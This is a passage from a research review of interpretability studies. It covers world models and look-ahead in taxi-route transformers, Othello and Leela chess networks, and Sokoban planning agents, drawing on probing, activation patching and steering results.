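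A model can therefore score better without having a better map. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained smaller models on the same random walks for *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), but for six passes through the data instead of one. Beckmann and colleagues compared one of these, trained by ordinary next-move prediction, with the large model. Intersection decoding was almost equally accurate for the two, at 99.7% and 99.6%, but the smaller model lost track of the taxi's position about a third as often and completed more detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses taxi compression and detour scores to assess world models, and some of the gains it reports could come from steadier tracking of the taxi's position.

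### What the repair shows

As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position code at layer 11 after every move. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score this closed.

| Test | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without illegal turns | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Successful detour rides | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

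The improvement shows that the rest of the model can make good use of a stronger position signal. But the model was failing to track the taxi's position, and the experimenters did this for it by supplying the true position at every step. The repair does not show that the model could do this unaided, and most of the gap on detours and compression remains. Some of the remaining failures may have other causes. In a separate run of the detour test, the model ended 10.7% of its rides in the wrong place without making an illegal turn.

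### Models with poor maps

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same internal tests to the models trained on shortest routes and found much weaker maps.

| Training rides | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where the position edit usually works | Next intersection found by probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Shortest routes, varied traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
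| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

For these models, the behavioural tests were right and the probe result was misleading. In the original study, linear probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar accuracy, 92.3%, for the model trained on shortest routes, but editing the position along the probe's directions produced the predicted turn in only 20.5% of scenes. Averaged position codes decoded the position less accurately, at 53.9%, but editing with them produced the predicted turn in 35.5% of scenes. This model made limited use of the taxi's position, even though the position was easy to decode.

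The kind of ride seems to matter more than the total amount of training. The model trained on routes with varied traffic processed about 8.4 billion tokens (moves and other symbols), including repeats, compared with 4.7 billion for the large random-walk model. But it was trained on fewer distinct rides, 31 million compared with 91 million, so the number of distinct rides may be part of the explanation.

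*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast on small grids. From layer 8 of 12 onwards, erasing the activations for all past directions did no harm to a model trained on random walks, which suggests that it had already combined the directions into a position. Models trained to find shortest paths depended on the directions in every layer.

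### The championship Othello model

No one seems to have published a comparable re-analysis of the championship Othello model. Yuan and Søgaard trained other models on the same games but did not trace the original model's errors to their causes. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* hypothesizes that the original model performed poorly because its training set was small.

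The championship model responds to detours similarly to the taxi model trained on shortest routes. That taxi model's share of valid rides fell to 69% with random detours at 1% of moves, and to 8% at 10%. The taxi model trained on random walks still completed nearly every ride at both rates. This similarity, like the championship model's probe errors, makes it more likely that the model represents the board inaccurately than that it represents the board accurately but occasionally misuses it.

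The methods used on the taxi model could test this. Researchers could decode the board just before each illegal move, correct the wrong squares at a middle layer, and see whether the model then chose a legal move. They could also compare the decoded boards after two openings that reach the same position but fail the compression test. If both boards were correct, something other than a faulty board would have to explain the low compression score.

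## Look-ahead and planning found inside chess and Sokoban networks

A network can find a strong move by looking ahead, or because the position resembles others in which a similar move worked. The move alone doesn't reveal which. In a puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as an example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that chooses the knight move could be doing any of the following:

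- recognising a familiar pattern, such as a knight sacrifice near the enemy king, without representing what comes next
- representing the future moves, so that a probe can read the rook move from its activations, whether or not this affects its choice
- using the future moves, so that it would stop choosing the knight move if an experimenter removed the information about the rook
- searching, which means generating several lines of play, judging where each one leads and choosing the best

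To look ahead, a network must represent a later move and use it, but it doesn't have to search. Look-ahead is also compatible with pattern recognition, because a stored pattern can include later moves. Much of the disagreement about chess networks comes from this overlap.

### One line of play in a chess network

The weaker network that Jenner and colleagues used to select their puzzles has about 390,000 adjustable weights, compared with Leela's 109 million. A puzzle qualified only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and the small network gave each of them at most 10%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was easy to predict and there was a single correct third move to look for. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the solver's second. Their selection leaves out puzzles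 that Leela solves internally but whose solution it does not play. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the tests on such puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues then patched in activations from the altered version of each puzzle, one square at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). At the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the squares of the first and third moves. Patching the strongest of these 61 remaining squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

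The most important square changes from layer to layer. It is the square the experimenters altered in early layers, the third move's square in middle layers, and the first move's square in late layers. One would expect this order if the network worked out the rook move to h4 and then used it to score the knight move to g6.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, seems to carry some of this information from one square to the other. It has a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. Jenner and colleagues set one of these weights to zero, the one that lets information pass from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however,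 removing the single link lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so it can't be the whole mechanism.

Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the network's 360 heads have weights that follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, except back to the square it would come from. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

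Patching shows that the network depends on something stored on the third move's square, but this could be vaguer than the move itself, such as a weakness near the king. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe that takes the square of the first move and predicts the square of the third. It was 92% accurate after layer 12, while the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a randomly initialised network. This makes it unlikely that the probe is computing the move itself rather than reading it from the network, although a classifier that used sensible chess features would be a stronger baseline than random weights.

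These results are good evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in the selected puzzles. Disturbing or removing information about the third move makes the correct first move less likely. The evidence is less complete than that from the Othello edits because no intervention writes a different third move into the activations to test whether the network switches to the first move that would prepare it.

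The selection also favours puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece there. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection. Jenner and colleagues found much weaker effects in the remaining 17%, where removing the single attention link did less damage than removing the head's other links. The mechanism they found may be partly specific to sacrifices.

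### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network but examined later moves in the solutions. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes also predicted the seventh move's square better than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low, and Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of what the network can represent.

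The strength of the effect depended on how the moves relate to each other. Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land and compared three arrangements of the last three moves:

| Last three moves of the line | Effect of patching the final move's square |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures on the square the solver has just moved to, and the solver then moves elsewhere | strong |
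| All three moves land on different squares | moderate |
| The solver's final move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to | weak |

Cruz proposes that the same ordering holds whether the three moves come first, third or fifth in the line. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out also seems to respond more to the arrangement than to the depth. One would expect something like a general procedure to reuse one mechanism at several depths, and this reuse is harder to explain with a separate stored pattern for each kind of combination. But the comparison relies on puzzle types with as few as 50 examples, and Cruz concedes that the results can't show whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

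The evidence about the opponent's moves is mixed. Probes found information about these moves, the second and fourth, but patching their squares had no clear direct effect when those squares differed from the solver's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that removing the best reply does not make the first move look worse.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. The experiment used 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, where Leela gave each line's first move a probability of about 50%. Patching the square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and the same held with A and B swapped. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines.

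The result suggests that the network represents two lines at once and that each line's later move supports its own first move. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves sum to one, so lowering B's score raises A's probability even when A's score stays the same. If A and B are the only moves and both score 2, the softmax gives each 50%. If the patch lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. Cruz's observation that the main attention head handles the two lines separately fits this simpler account. The experiment didn't test whether the two scores reflect a judgement of where each line leads, which determines whether the process amounts to search.

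### The case against learned search

In September 2024, the LessWrong user p.b. responded to Jenner and colleagues in the post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, arguing that all their evidence is consistent with "multi-move patterns". These are stored patterns that take into account where certain pieces will need to be able to go in later moves. A network with a general algorithm for looking ahead could apply it to unusual positions, whereas a network with stored patterns would have to see many versions of each pattern during training.

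To test this, p.b. used composed chess problems, which are designed to be hard to guess and look unlike positions from games. p.b. started with 193,704 problems from a German website and removed those with invented rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move. This left 1,895 problems, all of them wins for White. Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half. The post also uses the network's second output, its estimate of who will win, because if the network had found a forced win, this output should predict a win for White.

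Three results are evidence that Leela's network does not find checkmates by calculation. Human players and search programs find deep checkmates harder than shallow ones, but the network solved the deeper ones more often. Its estimate of White's winning chances averaged about 40% in the problems it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30% in those it failed. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate fell to zero even when the network had chosen the winning move.

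The depth result is the least convincing. The post suggests that composers of short problems choose more surprising first moves, and if so, the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of surprise. Most of the depths tested are also beyond any look-ahead found in the network. A checkmate in two is three moves long by Jenner and colleagues' way of counting, a checkmate in four is seven, and the problems went up to checkmate in nine. A network that looks only a few moves ahead would have to guess in the longer problems anyway.

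The low winning estimates are harder to dismiss. They suggest that in many of these problems, Leela's network found the right first move without finding the checkmate. However, the network calculates its move probabilities and its winning chances in separate final stages, so information about a later move could affect the move probabilities without much affecting the winning estimate.

In the comments, a member of Jenner's team replied that the problems were probably too hard, and that the network often chose the right first move because it looked natural. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such lucky solutions by removing every puzzle in which the small network found the solver's moves. A natural next step would be to check the network's estimated chances of winning on the remaining puzzles. If it has found the winning line in them, the estimates should be far higher than 40%.

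The two sides contradict each other less than the titles of their work suggest. Jenner and colleagues give evidence that the network represents later moves and uses them in certain difficult positions. They did not test whether it searches, and the team member who replied found it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of the network's strength. The post denies that "deliberate calculation", or search, explains a substantial part of the network's success with puzzles. It doesn't dispute the effects of the interventions, and its multi-move patterns must contain some information about later moves. A network that used such patterns to choose a move would be looking ahead in the sense used here. The post also concedes that its results fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

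How general the mechanism is remains in dispute. In the same discussion, p.b. suggested retraining the network on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should transfer to them, while patterns for beating an opponent should be of little use. But the member of Jenner's team expected a pretrained network to learn helpmates faster than a new one, mostly through something closer to pattern recognition than search, so faster learning could be explained by either look-ahead or pattern recognition.

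### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

A chess network of this kind has a fixed number of layers, so experimenters can't give it more computation for a move. They can give a recurrent Sokoban agent extra computing time by making it stand still. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC agents in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and took a "behaviourist" approach. They proposed crediting an agent with planning if it generalises to new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra computing time, whatever happens inside it.

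The DRC agent did well on all three counts. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. To test whether extra thinking time helped, Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This raised the success rate on levels of medium difficulty by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve, so waiting doesn't help every network that has a memory.

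The improvement from extra steps is better evidence of planning than a high success rate. The steps give the agent no new information about the level, so the improvement must come from further computation on the same input. But it doesn't show what the agent computes. For example, the agent's memory is blank at the start of a level, and a few extra steps might just let its activations settle into the range where its usual rules of thumb work best.

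An agent can also fail this test and still have a plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues examined a network without recurrence, which starts afresh at every step and so can't benefit from waiting. Their probe predicted the directions of its future pushes with an F1 score of 84.5 out of 100, about the same as for a DRC agent.

### Reading and redirecting a Sokoban plan

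Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. Besides the probe for box pushes, they trained one that predicts the side from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never" if it won't step there again.

Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square in question. Bush and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the raw input as a baseline, because a probe might predict a push from something as simple as a wall beside the box. The probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than this baseline. Giving the probes a 3×3 patch of squares improved the baseline considerably but made little difference to the probes on the agent's activations, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for each square at that square.

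This baseline is weak, however, because a future push can depend on the whole level and neither version of the baseline uses more than nine squares. The comparison therefore shows that the agent has combined information from distant squares, but not whether it did so by planning or by applying many rules of thumb.

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over these passes. In one specially designed level, the decoded plan was at first to push a box to a target by the shortest route, down a corridor. This would have sealed off another box. Within a few passes, the plan changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. Plans also appeared in levels from which the experimenters had removed the agent, although some of these plans later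 faded.

These examples suggest that the agent rejects bad plans, as the second condition requires. But they are a selection of individual cases, and a plan can improve over time without a separate step that evaluates it.

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They steered the agent by adding the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five sets of probes, for 200 levels of each type. The random directions had the same strength as the real ones.

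| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe directions | Agent's own route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set to another. Disturbing the short route is evidently sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. But the probe directions did much better in every layer. The experimenters marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent completed it. This goes beyond the chess interventions because the agent carried out a different plan after being given only part of it.

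Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more accurate probes also gained more from extra thinking time. This would be expected if the decoded plans cause the gain, but it is their weakest result, because most things about an agent improve during training and will therefore correlate.

Handmade levels make steering easy to measure, but the steering itself may also be easier on them. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed its next move as intended 49% of the time. Edits often failed when the intended push would have left a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious dead end.

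For the agent's own route, the corresponding figures were only 7% and 21%, although this intervention had worked best in the handmade levels. A later paper by members of the same team gives a likely reason. The agent's plan for its own steps matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the tests on standard levels included many moments when it was pushing one. On this evidence, the agent mainly plans what will happen to the boxes, and its own steps follow from that.

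### Moving in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that their DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting point without touching a box, even though each step carries a small penalty. They recorded 13,702 such circles on medium-difficulty levels and found that most began within the first five steps. They suspected that the agent circles to gain time to compute before it commits to a push. It has no action for standing still, and a hasty push can ruin a level, so circling is one of the few safe ways to gain that time.

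They tested this in four ways:

1. They made the agent stand still for six steps at the start of each level. About 75% of the early circles disappeared.
2. When the agent was about to begin a circle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of the levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.
3. They trained new agents that could stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper standing still became, the more it replaced walking in circles, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant.
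4. They compared decoded plans during circles with plans at the same point in other levels. The plans were worse when a circle began, with an F1 score of 51 instead of 68, and then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60.

The third test is the most convincing. Training penalises both kinds of delay, so an agent should keep delaying only if the benefit of the extra time outweighs the penalty. The fourth test is weaker than it looks because the researchers matched the levels by time but not by the quality of the plan, and a bad plan has more room for improvement than a good one.

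Most of the circles therefore seem to give the agent time to plan, although a minority are probably accidental. The agent also circles after it has made a level unsolvable, which serves no purpose. The paper calls the behaviour purposeful, but that doesn't have to mean the agent decides to stall. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a circle scored 31 out of 100, compared with 13 for always answering yes, so the agent doesn't appear to represent that it is circling. It may simply have learned to avoid pushing boxes while its plan is unsettled.

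This also helps to explain the behavioural result of Guez and colleagues. Making this agent stand still for six steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. On the levels this made solvable, the agent had been placing its first box about four steps too early when it didn't wait. The extra time helps mostly by preventing an early mistake that can't be undone, and the agent learned during training to get part of the same benefit by moving in circles.

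### How the agent builds a plan

Probes and steering show that the agent has a plan and follows it, but not how it makes one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces much of that process through the weights of a DRC agent. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels. In a path channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right when the box reaches that square. Other path channels hold the agent's own route or combine several directions.

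The agent updates these channels with kernels, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from its old value and those of its neighbours. The process has four parts:

1. **Starting:** Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and raise the path values next to them.
2. **Extending:** Other kernels lengthen each path, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. One set continues in a straight line, and a weaker set makes turns.
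3. **Pruning:** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, so another route can take its place.
4. **Choosing:** If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Suppose a box is on the first of six squares in a row and a target is on the sixth. In an idealised version of the process, the first step marks "right" on the first and fifth squares. One round of extension adds the second and fourth, and the next adds the third, which completes the path. If the third square had a wall, negative values would spread from it in both directions and erase both halves of the path.

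Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The agent keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. This prevents the two plans from suppressing each other.

These kernels encode the result of each push, which is part of a world model in the sense that matters for Sokoban. For example, a kernel for pushing right raises the value one square to the right, where the box would go.

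To test the classification, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step but let the agent recompute their values from the current input. The success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in the four other agents they trained, but they could not interpret 21 of the main agent's 96 channels.

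They conclude that probes in earlier work found a "predictive, not causal" representation, because those probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their figures support this more clearly for the agent's route than for the boxes. Editing the path channels for the agent's steps changed its next move as intended 53% of the time, compared with 21% for editing along the probe's directions. For boxes, the figures were 86% and 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The box probes had therefore found something close to what the agent uses, though in a less simple form.

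### Whether the Sokoban agent searches

The earlier of the two papers defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not do this. They saw the decoded plan change but found no sign of two plans at once, and they could not find separate values for competing plans with any probe. The thinking time a level required also had little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

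In their study of path channels, however, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent can hold two partial plans at once, and they identified the mechanism that selects between them. One level had two equally good routes to the target, down then right or right then down. Both routes were present in the channels at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels that connect the two directions to zero, both routes remained active.

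How the agent evaluates routes is less clear. Negative values eliminate impossible routes, which is a simple form of evaluation. But the channels don't appear to encode a route's length, even though training penalised every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two halves of a shorter path meet sooner and suppress the alternative. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The choice seems to depend more on which path connects first than on a comparison of predicted results. This process meets Bush and colleagues' looser conditions for planning, but it meets the stricter definition of search only if a path's strength counts as its predicted value, an interpretation the later paper tentatively supports.

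In the earlier paper, the researchers replaced the agent's final stage so that it could play on grids larger than the 10×10 ones it had trained on. It solved long zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed on anything larger, no matter how much thinking time it had. The later paper suggests that long paths fade before the agent can complete them. When the researchers multiplied the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level.

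## Correct moves computed and then overridden in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues searched for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela's network solves. The network might also look ahead in puzzles it gets wrong, with later layers discarding what earlier layers found. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), Sandmann and colleagues first reported that the network's middle layers solve some puzzles that its final output gets wrong. The latest version of their study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that look-ahead finds the right move in such puzzles, but a learned preference for safe moves then overrides that move.

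### Reading a move from every layer

Each of the network's 15 layers adds its own results to the activations it receives and rescales the sum. After the last layer, a final stage converts the activations of all 64 squares into move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues use a technique called the logit lens to read a move choice from an earlier layer. They zero out everything the later layers would add, keep the rescaling, and run the final stage as usual.

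Unlike a probe, the logit lens has no trained weights of its own, so it can't learn to solve the puzzle. Some researchers instead train a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. Such a decoder would tend to hide the cases of interest here, where an earlier layer and the final output differ.

The readings could still mislead, because the final stage never receives an earlier layer's activations in normal use. The best evidence that they are meaningful is that they can play chess, and play better as more layers run. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament in which each pair of readings played 400 games, always choosing their top move. They also ran each reading as a bot on Lichess. On the usual rating scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

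| Layers completed | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input only) | 351 | 545 |
| 1 | 609 | 631 |
| 6 | 993 | 815 |
| 11 | 1082 | 860 |
| 12 | 1117 | 946 |
| 13 | 1356 | 1205 |
| 14 | 1670 | 1482 |
| 15 (full network) | 2268 | 2099 |

The last three layers account for 60% of the total rating gain in the tournament. Move rankings in individual positions change much less smoothly than the ratings. A layer's ranking of the legal moves has little in common with the final ranking from the middle of the network until about the last three layers. In GPT-2 language models, by contrast, agreement with the final ranking rises almost steadily from layer to layer.

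### Forgotten puzzles

A puzzle is forgotten if the correct move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. The full network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The study's percentages imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 unsolved puzzles are forgotten, and that no layer solves the other 690.

For their main analysis, Sandmann and colleagues searched the full database of about 900,000 puzzles for forgotten ones that also met stricter conditions:

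- The solution is at least three moves long, counting both players' moves.
- A much weaker network gives the correct first move a probability below 5%.
- The weaker network gives the opponent's reply more than 70%.
- The full network gives each of the solver's later moves more than 50% when it reaches the position in which that move is due.

This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The last condition shows that the network can finish the winning line once someone has started it, but not that it foresaw the line. For comparison, the researchers collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solves and that pass similar filters.

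In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network's final choice is a quiet move instead. The position described at the start of this reference is typical. Black can win by capturing on f1 with the queen, but the network retreats the queen to c8, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind by Stockfish's evaluation. The table gives the probabilities of four queen moves as percentages.

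| Layers completed | Capture on f1 (wins) | Capture on h2 | Retreat to d7 | Retreat to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 45.7 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 60.3 | 23.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 13 | 88.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 14 | 30.6 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 24.7 | 37.0 |

The override is less dramatic in another mate in two, where the probability of the winning queen sacrifice falls from 57% to 36.0% in the last layer, just below the pawn move that now ranks first at 36.1%.

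### Look-ahead in puzzles the network fails

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect on the log odds of the correct first move. They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching this square lowered those log odds more than 95% of patches to random squares did. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

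They then cut the attention link from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, as in the puzzles the network solves. In 61.6%, cutting this one link had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. They ran the same test on four other heads that Cruz had associated with look-ahead. Two showed a similar pattern, and the other two showed no visible effect.

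Finally, probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones. Probes on a randomly initialised network also predict some third moves correctly, so part of that 79% does not require look-ahead. These random-network probes also did worse on forgotten puzzles than on solved ones. Some of the gap between 79% and 90% may therefore arise because the third move is harder to guess from the board in forgotten puzzles, rather than because the network looks ahead less well.

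The paper concludes that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". "Does not use it" is too strong, because in the example above, cutting the attention link lowers the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Information about the later move still raises the capture's probability in the final output, but something else outweighs it.

### How many of the hits are luck

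With 15 readings before the final output, the correct move will sometimes rank first by accident. In the example, after one layer, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, and the winning one leads with 46%. A single layer is very unlikely to have computed the checkmate, so this early lead probably reflects a crude bias toward captures. Nearly all the solutions begin with a forcing move, so such a bias would often put the correct move first in early layers.

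The change at the thirteenth layer looks more like the result of calculation. The winning capture rises from 60% to 88%, while the rival capture on h2 falls from 23% to 3%. This layer, which Jenner and colleagues call layer 12 because they count from zero, contains the attention head that carries look-ahead information.

As the most direct check for luck, Sandmann and colleagues took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first in the reading after the fourteenth layer. If the move ranked first by luck, cutting the look-ahead link should do no more harm than cutting other links.

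| Links cut | Correct move loses first place | Its log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead link in the main head | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other links in that head | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Strongest other link in that head | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Look-ahead links in two heads | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Strongest other link in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

At this layer, the correct move often ranks first by only a small margin, with a median probability of 39%, which is why cutting even irrelevant links sometimes makes another move rank first. But cutting the look-ahead links has a much larger effect, so in a substantial share of these puzzles the correct move ranks first because of look-ahead. The true share could be higher than the table suggests, because the information can also travel by other routes.

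However, the test covers fewer than half of the forgotten puzzles, the 3,781 of 8,648 in which the correct move still ranked first after the fourteenth layer. In the rest, the correct move had already lost its lead, often perhaps before the look-ahead heads had run, and it probably ranked first in some of them only by luck. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but this doesn't rule out luck, because lucky hits would appear in any network.

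Even with that reservation, the results indicate that a wrong move does not prove that the network failed to compute the solution, and that finding a working look-ahead mechanism is not enough to predict the move. Anyone who relied on the mechanism alone would have predicted the winning move in each of these puzzles, and the network never played it.

### A late shift towards safe moves

To find out what outweighs the solution, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. They used the scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that rates features such as king safety and threats separately, in hundredths of a pawn. For each legal move, they calculated how much it would change a term, then averaged these changes using the layer's move probabilities as weights:

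preference = Σ (probability of move × change in the term)

Suppose a layer assigns 60% probability to a move that improves the player's king safety by 10 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 20. Its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so its choices reduce king safety by 2 points on average.

Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about the twelfth layer, the readings shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

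This is consistent with quiet moves replacing forcing ones, but it is only a correlation. The shift happens in the same layers where the network becomes much stronger, and becoming stronger at chess partly means no longer making reckless attacks. The averages also describe ordinary positions, so they can't explain why the network drops the solution in a particular puzzle.

### Steering the network away from safety

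Sandmann and colleagues tested the explanation by steering the network's activations. For each term and layer, they calculated the direction of activation change that would most quickly raise the final preference for that term, averaged over positions from ordinary play. They added or subtracted this direction at all 64 squares. They chose the steering strength on a random half of the 10,000 general puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

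The best intervention, applied after the fourteenth layer, weakened the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. It raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random directions did much worse. At the best strength, where the added direction is half as long as a typical square's activations, the network solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the strict forgotten set, which was not used to choose the setting.

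These effects are large, but steering may do more than uncover hidden answers. In the general set, the steered network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. By these percentages, about 240 of the 519 new solutions had never been the top choice at any layer. The network's look-ahead may have partly worked out some of these answers without ranking them first. Or steering may make the network favour bold moves, which helps because puzzle solutions are usually bold.

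Sandmann and colleagues examined a version of the second explanation, that the directions just promote captures, checks and sacrifices. Across 31 scoring terms, those more closely tied to such moves tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety-related terms recovered clearly more puzzles than this correlation would predict, and the fourth, the player's own king safety, recovered only slightly more. A general preference for forcing moves therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

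Steering at an early layer provides better evidence of an override. When the researchers steered after the third layer towards exposing the opponent's king, the network solved 240 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the last layer. The steering therefore seems mainly to have weakened whatever the last layer does to suppress the move. If it had helped the network find the solution, the gain should have appeared sooner.

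All these steering tests use puzzles, which are often designed so that the cautious move is wrong, so they don't show that a bolder network would play better games. They also don't identify which parts of the network produce the caution, a limitation that Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the training asked for

A network can also drop a good move because of how it was trained. Leela's network learns to imitate the engine's search, not to solve puzzles. In each training position, the target for a move is the share of search visits it receives. If the search missed the solutions to the forgotten puzzles, training would favour dropping them.

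Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on every forgotten puzzle with the original training settings. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have trained the network to play the solution.

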